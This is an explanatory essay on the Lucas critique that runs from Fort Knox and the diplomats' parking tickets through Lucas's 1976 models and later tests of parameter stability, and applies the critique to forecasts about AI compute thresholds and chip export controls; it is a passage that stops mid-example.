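# The Lucas critique and forecasting the effects of AI policy from behavior before the policy

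## Forecasting a policy's effects from behavior before the policy

Governments and researchers often forecast a policy's effects by finding a regularity in past data, such as the share of a pay rise that households spend, and assuming that it will still hold once the policy changes. The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is that people act on what they expect from the government, so a change of policy can change the regularity itself. Lucas was criticizing the economic models of his day, but his objection applies to any policy that people can see coming and have reason to adjust to, including laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

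The United States has kept gold in a depository at Fort Knox, Kentucky, since 1937. According to the U.S. Mint's *Fort Knox Bullion Depository*, the vaults hold 147.3 million ounces, and for many years the only gold to leave has been the small samples that auditors test for purity. No one has ever robbed the depository. Suppose that a budget official compares guard spending with the number of robberies in each year. Because there were no robberies in any year, any line fitted to the data will show no relationship between the two, and the official could wrongly conclude that removing the guards would save money without leading to robberies.

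The robbery counts are zero because of the guards. Would-be robbers see the defenses, expect to fail, and stay away. Without the guards, they would no longer expect to fail.

The official's mistake comes partly from a gap in the data, because the table has no years without guards and nobody should extrapolate to them. But more data of the wrong kind would not fix it. Suppose that on a few nights over the decades a snowstorm kept most of the guards at home, and nobody outside knew. The table would then include nights with hardly any guards and still no robberies. It would be reckless to conclude that the government could announce the permanent withdrawal of the guards with the same result. Robbers act on what they believe about the guards, tonight and next month, and an absence they never hear about doesn't change those beliefs.

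### Tracking forecasts and conditional forecasts

If the Treasury asks how many robberies to expect at Fort Knox next year with the guards in place, the official can use the table to answer "none" and will almost certainly be right. This is a *tracking forecast*, a forecast of what comes next while present policy continues. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a given policy, such as withdrawing the guards. Lucas held that a model's good record at tracking is no evidence for its conditional forecasts. For example, the table's accuracy with the guards in place is no evidence that robberies would stay at zero without them.

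Thieves may have no interest in gold bars that weigh 27.5 pounds apiece, or plenty of thieves may be interested but deterred by the guards. Both explanations fit the zeros and forecast no robberies for every year since 1937, so almost ninety years of correct forecasts don't show which is right. They differ only about what would happen without guards, which is what the official wants to know. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts the precise statement of this difficulty among the main achievements of twentieth-century econometrics, the statistical study of economic data. Many models, with different accounts of cause and effect, can fit the same data, and a forecaster who wants to choose among them needs assumptions from outside the data, in this case about what thieves want.

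Errors are also easier to correct in tracking. When behavior drifts, the errors show up within a month or a quarter, and the forecaster can adjust the estimates without knowing why it drifted. A legislature deciding whether to pass a law can't correct its forecast this way, because the errors appear only after the law is in force.

A forecaster can also be good at conditional forecasting but bad at tracking. A criminologist may be unable to predict whether a town will have 40 or 60 burglaries next month, yet still be right that burglaries would rise sharply if the police went on strike.

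### Diplomats and their parking tickets

The subject's terms are easier to learn from a case in which the policy actually changed. Until the autumn of 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking tickets in Manhattan because diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, report over 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002, with more than $18 million in outstanding fines. They compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country.

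Diplomats from countries that score as more corrupt ran up more unpaid tickets. Egypt's averaged 141 a year each; those from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had none. A regular link of this sort, between the conditions people face and what they do, is a *behavioral relation*. The simplest version that Fisman and Miguel fitted, using data from before and after the change of policy, comes to

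ln T = a + 0.48 C + 0.05 N − 4.41 E

where T is the expected number of unpaid tickets for a country's mission, C is the corruption index, N is the number of diplomats at the mission, and E is 0 before enforcement began and 1 afterwards. The constant a sets the general level. Because the left side is a logarithm, each term works as a proportional change. Nigeria scores 1.01 on the index and Norway −2.35, a difference of 3.36. Multiplying by 0.48 gives 1.61, and a fall of 1.61 in the logarithm is a fall of about 80 percent in tickets.

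The numbers 0.48, 0.05 and 4.41 are *parameters*: numbers in a model that fix how strong a relation is. (AI engineers use the same word for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is a different matter.)

In 2002 the *policy rule* changed. A policy rule is the settled way a government sets a policy, as opposed to a single decision. Under the old rule, the city wrote tickets but never collected the fines. In October 2002, the State Department let the city revoke the diplomatic plates of any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. Diplomats could work out from the new rule what to expect the next month. They would have learned little about this if the police had instead towed one ambassador's car once and then gone back to their old ways. Under the new rule, unpaid tickets fell from 0.90 per diplomat per month to 0.02.

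A forecaster in City Hall in the summer of 2002 would have had almost five years of tickets to study, and could have predicted the monthly totals fairly well. Tickets dropped after the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001, and a forecaster working from recent months would have missed the drop and then caught up. But E was 0 in every row of the data, so even the most careful statistics could not have produced the 4.41, just as they could not show from the Fort Knox table what the guards are worth. A forecaster who carried the old average forward would have overestimated the tickets under the new rule more than fortyfold.

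Before enforcement, diplomats collected more tickets the longer they had lived in New York, perhaps because they learned that nothing would happen to them. Among diplomats from less corrupt countries, this pattern almost entirely disappeared once enforcement began. The link between tickets and corruption at home looks more stable, since Fisman and Miguel estimate that its strength changed by only −0.01 after enforcement. However, the standard error on that estimate is 0.28, so the link could have nearly disappeared or nearly doubled.

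Economists call a parameter *policy-invariant* if it stays the same when the policy changes. *Economic World Model* (2026), a review of economic modeling methods, requires this stability for using estimated relations to compare policies. The ticket data show how hard this stability can be to check, even after the policy has changed.

The last term is *reduced-form relation*, which means a relation fitted to past data without modeling the choices that produced it. The ticket equation is an example, because it leaves out how a diplomat benefits from a convenient parking space or is harmed by losing the plates. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, complains that economists use the term loosely. He points out that the textbook meaning is stricter: an equation with the outcome on one side and, on the other, only factors that the model takes as given and influences that nobody observes.

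Haile also notes, as critics of reduced forms tend not to, that these relations can answer questions about policies that leave the link between the given factors and the outcome unchanged. If the missions had planned to add staff in 2002, with immunity unchanged, the city could reasonably have used a ticket equation to guess the result, roughly 5 percent more tickets for each additional diplomat. The same equation could not help predict the effect of the license plate rule, because that rule changed the consequences of getting a ticket.

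Modeling people's choices explicitly doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. In a simple economic model of crime, people weigh the gain from an offense against the expected punishment. The model implies that diplomats of every nationality would park illegally if they faced no punishment, but Norwegian diplomats, among others, still followed the parking rules.

### The actors and policies in forecasts about AI

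New York could measure its policy's effects once enforcement had begun, but in the summer of 2002 it could only forecast them. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a work on monetary economics, follows Heckman in making the same distinction between the effect of an intervention that occurred and the effect of one that nobody has yet observed. Forecasts about AI policy mostly concern interventions that nobody has yet observed, and lawmakers are producing many of them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

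*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a computer simulation of economic policy after widespread automation, in which people and firms follow fixed rules of behavior whatever the government does. The paper acknowledges that this "invites the Lucas critique", and that in reality the most powerful party, the foreign owner of the income from AI, would respond most strongly. The modelers did allow that owner one response, choosing where to book the income, and it mattered enough that they had to add a provision against tax avoidance to the policy. The simulation also doesn't let anyone respond to an announced tax before it takes effect.

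Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from designing chips to using the finished products. Three groups matter most here: AI developers, which train models; chip sellers and buyers, which design, make, resell or buy the specialized processors that models run on; and states, which make policies and respond to one another's.

Two kinds of policy recur. One is a legal duty, such as reporting or testing, that applies to a model or its developer once the training passes a certain size. The usual measure of size is *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train the model. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The totals are very large. A chip that performs 10^15 such operations a second would need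 more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure that the European Union's AI Act uses. Ten thousand of those chips working together would need about twelve days. (FLOP counts a total. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extends past patterns to project how many models such a law will cover. Its statistical model estimated that 23 AI models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 recorded by the research group Epoch AI. The median projection nearly doubles in 2025, grows more slowly in each later year, and reaches 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5 percent chance of more than 306. The close match for 2024 shows that the statistical model tracked the count well. The projection rests on the stated assumption that the fitted intervals will continue to hold, which is a fair way to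 describe a trend. But a regulator who reads 165 as the number of models that will carry legal duties is using it as a conditional forecast, which also assumes that developers will go on choosing the size of their training runs as if the threshold did not exist. A developer could avoid the duties by keeping its training runs just below the threshold.

The other recurring policy is the *export control*, a legal limit on selling certain goods or technology abroad. For AI, the most important of these goods are advanced chips. A government may ban their sale to certain countries or require sellers to get a license first. The quickest way to estimate the effect is to take the number of chips the target country bought last year and subtract those the control forbids. This assumes that sellers will keep offering the same products, and buyers will keep ordering the same amounts through the same channels,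 until the control stops them. But sellers can design chips that fall just inside the limit, and buyers can stock up before the control takes effect or look for a middleman in a third country afterward.

A forecast that subtracts the forbidden chips also leaves out how the target country's government might respond. It may pay its own manufacturers to make substitutes, or cut off materials that the other side's industry needs. The forecast assumes that states will go on trading as before, whatever restrictions they meet. The parking tickets are a poor guide here, because diplomats stopped parking illegally when the penalties became too high for them, and none of them could retaliate against New York for its new rule. A state can retaliate, and it may accept a loss of its own if it expects the other side to back down.

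## Lucas's 1976 argument, step by step

Lucas wrote his paper during a dispute about whether a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. A. W. Phillips had found in British records for 1861 to 1957 that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists drew similar curves for price inflation, and the downward-sloping line became known as the *Phillips curve*. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow called the American version a "menu of choice" between unemployment and price stability. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, point out that Samuelson and Solow also warned that the curve might move if people's expectations of inflation changed, but most readers remembered the menu rather than the warning.

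In his December 1967 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Milton Friedman disputed the idea that policymakers could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. Edmund Phelps made a similar case around the same time. If workers expect prices to rise by 2 percent and employers offer raises of 5 percent, the jobs look well paid and more people take them. But if prices then rise by 5 percent, the raises buy nothing extra, and once workers expect 5 percent inflation, the same offers no longer attract them. Friedman concluded that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so the gain can't last.

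According to Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, the large statistical models of the economy in the late 1960s predicted that the United States could hold unemployment at 4 percent by accepting inflation of 4 percent a year. Lucas presented his critique in April 1973 at a conference in Rochester, New York, whose organizer had asked him to survey the evidence on the Phillips curve (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*). By the time the paper was published in 1976, inflation had peaked at 12 percent and unemployment at 9 percent. The combination of high inflation and high unemployment helped make his argument famous, although the oil price rises of those years are another possible explanation for that combination. The paper itself hardly mentions current events.

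### Fixed parameters and Lucas's replacement

Lucas writes the standard model of his day as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) lists the facts that describe the economy in period t, such as output, employment and prices. x(t) lists influences from outside the model, including those the government controls, such as tax rates. ε(t) stands for random shocks, such as a bad harvest. The economist chooses F, the form of the equations, in advance and estimates θ (theta), the list of parameters, from past data. In the parking ticket equation, θ would include the numbers 0.48 and 0.05.

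To compare two policies, the economist puts different future values of x into the equations, say a tax rate of 20 percent and then 25 percent, and works out y in each case. F and θ stay the same in both calculations.

The equations describe what households and firms do, and much of what they do depends on what they expect. Suppose a firm hires 10 workers for every $1 million of subsidy it expects next year, and the government has always renewed 90 percent of each year's subsidy. The firm will then hire 9 workers for every $1 million of current subsidy, and an economist who estimates θ as 9 will have measured the relation correctly. Then the government announces a $1 million subsidy for one year only. The firm expects no subsidy next year and hires nobody, but the model still predicts 9 new workers.

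The 9 is the product of 10, which describes the firm, and 0.9, which describes what the firm has learned to expect from the government. An economist who keeps θ at 9 assumes that the firm still expects a renewal that the government has ruled out. Lucas argues that the true relation itself changes with the policy, so even a good estimate of the old relation is wrong for the new policy.

His replacement has two equations:

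x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The upper equation is the policy rule, which gives the government's choice as a function G of the state of the economy, with parameters λ (lambda) and random departures η(t) (eta). In the lower equation, θ has become θ(λ) because the parameters of people's behavior depend on the parameters of the rule. In the subsidy example, λ is 0.9 and θ(λ) is 10 times λ. A change of policy is now a change in λ, which alters both the subsidies the government pays and how firms respond to each dollar. A forecaster therefore needs to know how θ varies with λ, not just a single estimate of θ.

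Lucas claimed little originality for this argument. He found most of it already implicit in the work of Frank Knight, John Muth and Friedman, and he credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, two founders of econometrics, with anticipating his criticisms. But Goutsmedt and colleagues show that Marschak and Tinbergen thought policy seldom changed the structure of the economy, so economists could usually treat that structure as fixed. Lucas thought that any new policy people understood would normally change it.

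### Household spending

The first of his three examples uses Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed fraction k of their *permanent income*. This is the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven income they actually expect. People can't look up their permanent income, so they have to forecast it. Muth worked out the best forecast when some changes in income last and others are temporary. It is an average of past incomes in which the weight shrinks by a constant factor, also called λ, for each period further back. (Lucas uses the letter in two senses. In this example λ is the weight on past income and has nothing to do with the policy rule.)

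Putting Muth's forecast into Friedman's theory gives, apart from a random term,

c(t) = k(1 − β)y(t) + kβ(1 − λ)[y(t) + λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …]

where c is spending, y is now income alone, and β is the value today of a dollar next period. An economist who fitted this equation to past data would find that it worked well.

The derivation assumes that consumers know how their income behaves and forecast accordingly. Muth called this assumption *rational expectations*, meaning that people's forecasts match, on average, the process that produces the events. People can still be wrong in any given year, but they don't repeat an error they could correct with the available information.

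Now suppose that the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. Take k as 0.9, β as 0.95 and λ as 0.6, which are illustrative values. Permanent income rises by $1,000 on the day of the announcement, so spending rises by $900 a year at once. The fitted equation treats the first payment like any other rise in income, which might not last. It predicts only a share of the true effect in the first year:

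(1 − β) + β(1 − λ) = 1 − βλ = 0.43

That is $387 instead of $900. The predicted share rises to 66 percent in the second year and 79 percent in the third as more of the extra income enters the average.

If people know that the $1,000 is a single payment, the equation's forecast is too high. Permanent income rises by only a fraction 1 − β of the payment, or $50, and spending rises by $45, but the equation again predicts that spending will rise by $387. This forecast is more than eight times the true figure, whereas for the permanent supplement it was less than half.

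The error doesn't always disappear with time, either. Lucas considers a supplement that grows at a steady rate. With the same illustrative values and growth of 2 percent a year, the forecast settles at about 40 percent below the true effect, because an average of past incomes never catches up with growth that consumers already expect.

A policy can also change the weights in the equation. One example is a program of random payments and charges that average zero but double the variance of temporary income. Current income would then predict future income less well, so a sensible consumer would give more weight to past income, and by Muth's formula λ would rise from 0.6 to about 0.70. (Lucas writes that this weight falls, but the formula in his footnote implies that it rises.) The program would change the variance of spending but not its average, and a forecaster who kept λ at 0.6 would get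 the variance wrong indefinitely.

Consumers understand all of these policies in advance. If the permanent supplement arrived unannounced and people mistook it for an ordinary pay rise, the fitted equation could be right in the first year. Lucas grants that governments can sometimes fool people, but he replies that a forecaster then cannot know what people will believe, and so has no reason to trust the fitted equation.

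### A tax credit for investment

The second example shows how large the errors can be. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax policy affects firms' purchases of equipment. Lucas considered their study conditional forecasting at its best, but it assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. Governments often fight recessions with an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. When they do, they want firms to see the credit as temporary and hurry to buy.

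Consider a machine that costs $100 and a credit of 10 percent. What matters to the firm is the cost of using the machine for a year:

cost = (1 + r) × price today − (1 − δ) × expected price next year

Here r is the yearly cost of the money tied up in the machine, and δ (delta) is the fraction of the machine that wears out each year. Both prices are net of any credit. Next year's price matters because the firm will still own what remains of the machine, and a buyer would pay no more for it than for a new machine of the same capacity. Lucas takes r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson. With no credit now or later, a year's use costs $114 − $85, or $29.

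If firms believe a new credit is permanent, both prices fall to $90 and the cost falls to $26.10. The saving is only $2.90 because the credit also lowers the value of the machine the firm will own next year. If firms are sure the credit will be gone next year, today's price is $90 and next year's is $100, so a year's use costs $102.60 − $85, or $17.60.

Expectations also matter in years without the credit. Suppose the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one. In an off year, the chance of a credit next year is one in five, so the expected price is $98, and a year's use costs $30.70. Firms have a reason to wait, because a machine bought now will lose value if the credit comes back.

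| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Cost of a year's use, credit on | Fall in cost when the credit starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is a surprise and then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the effects on investment are proportional to the figures in the last column. The credit that is available every other year has about 7 times the effect of the permanent one (19.90/2.90), and the credit that is off for five years and on for one has about 4.5 times the effect.

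The general formula for the fall in cost, as a multiple of the credit, is

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where q is the chance that a year without the credit precedes a year with it, and p is the chance that the credit, once on, stays on for another year. A permanent surprise has q = 0 and p = 1, which gives r + δ, or 0.29. A frequent but always temporary credit has q = 1 and p = 0, which gives 2 + r − δ, or 1.99. The numbers p and q describe the government's rule, so they belong in λ, and the response of investment to a given credit is part of θ(λ).

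The last column measures the effect of turning the credit on where firms already know the pattern. Adopting the five-years-off, one-year-on pattern is a different change. Compared with never offering a credit, it lowers the cost by $11.40 in an on year but raises it by $1.70 in each off year. Some of the investment in on years therefore replaces investment in off years.

Lucas offers the multiples only as orders of magnitude. He assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expects that a more realistic delay would make the 4.5 somewhat smaller. He also leaves out that a government would time its credits to the business cycle. Even so, he concludes that a temporary credit may stimulate investment several times more than Hall and Jorgenson's estimates indicate, so the critique can also imply that a policy will have a larger effect than forecast.

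### Inflation and output

Lucas illustrated the mechanism behind the Phillips curve in a 1988 speech, *What economists do* (Lucas, 2011). He imagined an experiment at Kennywood Park, an amusement park in Pittsburgh where visitors exchange dollars for tickets at the gate and pay for rides in tickets. One Sunday, without telling anyone, the cashiers give 8 tickets per dollar instead of 10. Visitors buy fewer rides. Many ride operators think their own ride is losing its appeal and send workers home. The cashiers could instead produce a boom by handing out extra tickets, but they couldn't do so Sunday after Sunday, because the operators would find out what was happening.

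The 1976 paper puts sellers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of the good in his own market but not the general level of prices. If his price rises because local demand is strong, he should produce more. If all prices are rising together, he has no reason to. Since he can't tell which is happening, he attributes part of any unexpected rise to his own market. Adding up all the sellers gives

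output above trend = b × s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where b is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they think is local, and s is the share of an unexpected rise that they put down to local demand. (Lucas writes these as β and θ, letters that already have other meanings here.)

Suppose b × s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so everyone expects 2 percent. Output is then 1 percent above trend in a year with 4 percent inflation and 1 percent below trend in a year with none. An economist who plots the data will find a stable upward line and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4 percent to get 1 percent more output. But once sellers expect 4 percent, the difference in the brackets is zero and output returns to trend.

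The slope can change as well. In the model, s is the variance of local price movements divided by the total variance of prices. If local and general movements are equally variable, s is one half. If an erratic policy doubles the variance of general movements, s falls to one third, because sellers learn that most price surprises don't come from their own market. Even unexpected inflation then has less effect on output.

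Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, explain why economists' tests of Friedman's claim were misleading. Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon each assumed that people forecast inflation by averaging past inflation, with weights that add up to one. They estimated that the Phillips curve shifts by less than a point when this forecast rises by one point, which seemed to leave the government a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But weights that add up to one are sensible only if a rise in inflation tends to persist, and in the data inflation tended to fall back. If 60 percent of a rise usually carries over to the next year, people who know this will raise their forecast by only 0.6 points for each point that inflation rises. The test will then estimate a shift of 0.6, even though the curve moves one for one with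 people's actual expectations.

Lucas derives the same false result from his model. When a fraction ρ (rho) of inflation carries over to the next year, a fitted equation has a positive coefficient on this year's inflation and a smaller negative one on last year's. Economists usually estimated the long-run effect by adding the two coefficients, which gives b × s × (1 − ρ). If b × s is 0.5 and ρ is 0.6, each extra point of inflation appears to raise output permanently by 0.2 percent, though the true lasting gain in the model is zero.

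Past inflation also can't show that the policy is about to change. Thomas Sargent compares this to American football, an example Hall and Sargent repeat. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards, and if it is getting nowhere, it usually punts, or kicks the ball away, on the fourth. If the league allowed only three downs, fans would expect frequent punts on the third, even though nothing in past games would suggest it.

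*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post by the economist David Glasner on his blog Uneasy Money, objects that the Phillips curve example rests on very narrow assumptions: there is only one good, all markets clear, and the only possible error is that sellers misjudge the general price level. Glasner compares generalizing from this example to drawing an equilateral triangle and concluding that the sides of every triangle are equal. The objection is a good one against the claim that inflation can never have a lasting effect on output, which one example can't establish. It is weaker against the critique, because one example is enough to show that a stable relationship in past data need not give policymakers a set of options to choose from.

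The critique also doesn't require people to forecast as well as rational expectations assumes. Goutsmedt and colleagues call rational expectations a possible solution to the problem Lucas raised, not a consequence of it. Friedman thought the initial effects of higher inflation lasted two to five years, and Mankiw and Reis report that economists now routinely build models in which people pay limited attention or learn slowly. In such models a government can gain from higher inflation for longer. But if people's expectations eventually respond to the policy, θ changes too, and a forecaster who holds it fixed will overstate the lasting gain.

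### What Lucas thought could still be forecast

Lucas did not think that forecasters should throw away their models. He noticed that they rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and lowered an equation's constant term if its recent forecasts had been too high. These practices make sense if θ drifts, but not if it is fixed, since older data would then only make the estimates more precise. Lucas borrowed a description of drift from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which each period's θ is the previous period's plus a random step. After one quarter θ has hardly moved, and a forecast can be accurate. After 100 quarters θ has typically moved ten times as far as after one, and this distance keeps growing without limit, which makes long-term simulations worthless.

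Lucas argues that the models can fail to predict a new policy's effects even over the next few quarters, because some policies change θ immediately. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people's take-home pay falls but their permanent income hardly does. They keep spending almost as before, so the share of take-home pay that they spend rises at once.

Lucas was more hopeful about policy rules that people understand. If a tax credit starts automatically in every recession, firms can learn the pattern, and an economist who knows it too can work out their response, as in the table above. The rule can be active, since G lets policy depend on the state of the economy. Lucas says he has not shown that rules are better than leaving decisions to officials' judgment. He claims that economists can't measure in advance how well such judgment will work. Chatelain and Ralf (2020),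 in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that he overstated how hard it is to estimate a policy's effects when the policy itself responds to the economy, and that this held back research on active policy for years.

The effects of new and ad hoc policies are the hardest to forecast. To judge the effect of the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962, an economist would have to know what rule corporations thought the government was following. Lucas thinks this may be impossible to know, because corporations had no earlier pattern to go by. He also sees no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of the effects of future ad hoc tax policies. The first laws on training AI models raise the same problem. A developer has no record from which to judge how strictly a new regulator will enforce its rules or how soon the legislature will amend them,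 so a forecaster has to guess what the developer will expect.

Lucas concludes that policymakers must take citizens into their confidence if they want to forecast how citizens will respond. He means that outsiders can predict people's responses only when they and the public have the same view of what the government will do. He isn't assuming that people can guess the government's intentions. He adds that this conclusion fits well with a preference for democracy.

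Telling people about a rule is not enough if they doubt that the government will keep to it. Hall and Sargent describe the best-known case, which Finn Kydland and Prescott analyzed in 1977. A central bank may promise low inflation, but once people believe the promise, the bank can raise output for a while by breaking it. People who see this coming will expect higher inflation from the start. A forecaster who believed the promise would put the wrong λ into θ(λ), even if they knew exactly how θ depends on λ.

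The argument also doesn't establish how far θ moves in any particular case. Lucas and Sargent accepted that it is an empirical question whether a model's parameters stay the same when policy changes. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, documents that many of the economists whose models Lucas attacked granted his logic but doubted that the shifts were large enough to matter in practice.

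## How much estimated relations shift when policy changes

A relation can depend on the policy rule, as Lucas argued, but shift so little when the rule changes that holding it fixed makes a forecast almost no less accurate. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered for the relations economists had estimated. Economists have since argued about whether the shifts are small or the tests are too weak to detect them.

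### Testing for a break

The usual test is for *super exogeneity*. In an equation that links the money people hold to interest rates, for example, interest rates are super exogenous if the equation's parameters stay the same when the process that sets interest rates changes.

The economist first models the rule the government follows in setting policy and looks for a date when that rule changed, then tests whether the behavioral equation changed on the same date. If only the rule changed, the equation was stable under that particular change. If both changed together, the critique is a plausible explanation for the change in the equation. If the rule never changed, the data can't show whether the critique applies.

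The second step often relies on the Chow test, which compares one equation for the whole period with separate equations for the years before and after the break:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(T − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate ones, k is the number of coefficients in each equation, and T is the number of observations. Suppose an equation with 2 coefficients covers 100 quarters, and splitting it reduces the sum of squared errors from 110 to 100. Then F is 5/1.04, or 4.8. If the coefficients had not changed, F would exceed 3.1 only 5 percent of the time, so the economist concludes that they changed.

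Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, applied both steps to American data for 1966 to 1997. They began with a rule for how the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets its interest rate in response to inflation and output. When they fitted the rule to the years up to the third quarter of 1979, its typical error was 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 points afterward. Formal tests gave mixed support for a break, but they treated October 1979 as one because the Federal Reserve changed its procedures that month, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman.

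Next they tested a *backward-looking* model, in which inflation and output depend only on past values, as in the models Lucas criticized. The p-value was 0.35, meaning that if nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large 35 percent of the time. They also tested *forward-looking* models, which include people's expectations of future inflation and output. Economists had developed these models to hold up when policy changes, yet the simplest one failed the test with a p-value below one in 100 trillion, entirely because the constants in its equations had shifted. A version with more persistent shocks also failed, with a p-value of 0.0015.

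The forward-looking models fitted the data poorly even before 1979, so their failure doesn't show that people ignore the future. A model can include expectations and still misdescribe what people want or how they forecast. The backward-looking model wasn't perfectly stable either. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of fixing it in advance, they found one in 1983 (p = 0.019).

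Passing the test is also weak evidence that a relation would hold under policies no government has tried. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* quotes Engle, Hendry and Richard as saying that data can refute the claim that a relation survived past changes, but that the claim that it would survive every change must remain a conjecture.

### Small shifts or weak tests

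Failing to find a break is little evidence that a relation is stable if the test would have missed a real one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked whether the super-exogeneity test would miss one. The data came from a real-business-cycle model, an artificial economy in which households and firms plan ahead. The critique mattered a good deal in that economy, but the test could not detect it in small samples.

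Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's model reproduces real economic fluctuations poorly and that its central bank follows money supply rules, which are hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. He ran a similar experiment with equations and interest rate rules based on estimates from American data. The simulated economy followed one rule for 120 quarters, then another for 120. People in it looked ahead and understood each rule as soon as it took effect, so the critique held by construction. He then fitted a backward-looking model and ran the Chow test, repeating this 5,000 times for each pair of rules.

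The test found a break in about 5 percent of samples when the policy rule had not changed, and in a median of 6 percent and at most 15.8 percent when it had. Rudebusch attributes the result to small shifts in the coefficients. He thinks weak tests are an unlikely explanation, because similar tests find breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in many other models. But a test that detects a large break in one equation can miss a smaller one in another.

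Whether the shifts are small also depends on the forecast. In the most forward-looking version of his economy that still roughly matches American data, the weights on past inflation add up to between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on the rule. That range makes little difference to a forecast for next quarter. But if output stays above trend permanently, the long-run effect on inflation is proportional to 1/(1 − sum of weights), which is 3.6 when the sum is 0.72 and 10 when it is 0.90.

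Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a flaw in using the Chow test, which assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the break. In their simulations, the policy change cut the variance of the errors in the output and inflation equations by more than half. The test therefore compares a shift in the calm years with an average error variance that includes the noisy years. Uncorrected, it detected the break in these equations at most 10 percent of the time, and correcting for the unequal errors raised that rate about fivefold. With the correction, they also found that the critique mattered in actual American data.

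Part of this disagreement is about how much policy changed. Estimates of the Federal Reserve's rule before 1979 suggest that it raised interest rates by only 0.8 or 0.9 points for each point of inflation, so real interest rates fell as inflation rose. Rudebusch's method can't handle a rule that fails to contain inflation, so he raised the figure to 1.1. Lubik and Surico used 0.4 for the early period, which allows expectations of inflation to become self-fulfilling. When they simulated a milder change, from 1.5 to 2.5, the correction mattered much less.

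### The Keynesian reply

The economists whose models Lucas criticized had a simpler explanation for why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Oil prices jumped after October 1973, and a *supply shock* like this raises firms' costs, so prices can rise while output and employment fall. This can happen even if people respond to policy exactly as before.

Goutsmedt and colleagues describe how the younger Keynesians tested their case. Alan Blinder reasoned that if inflationary policy had changed how people form expectations, the weights on past inflation in a simple forecasting equation should have changed too. He found no significant change between 1955 and 1987. But his test was of the same general type as Chow's, so it may have missed a real shift for the reasons given by Lindé and by Lubik and Surico.

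Olivier Blanchard took a Phillips curve that a forecasting firm had estimated in 1978 and re-estimated it with each new year of data after Volcker tightened monetary policy. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. Blanchard warned that this could mean either that people hadn't changed how they formed expectations or that expectations had little effect on wages. He found that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. The difference may arise because bond traders lose money quickly if they misjudge the central bank, while many wages stay fixed for a year or more.

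Stanley Fischer complained that the Lucas critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support. Lucas replied in a letter that there was "a mountain of evidence," and Fischer answered that this evidence consisted of examples, not demonstrations. The supply shocks of the 1970s are a good reason not to treat that decade as proof that estimated relations shift a lot when policy changes.

### How good policy flattens the Phillips curve

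A measured relation can also change even if people's behavior stays the same. McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2020 that the Phillips curve looks flatter in the data when the central bank is better at stabilizing inflation. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* treats this flattening as an example of the Lucas critique, in a relation where the usual tests had found little evidence of it.

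Suppose that inflation, measured from its target, follows

inflation = 0.5 × (output above trend) + supply shock

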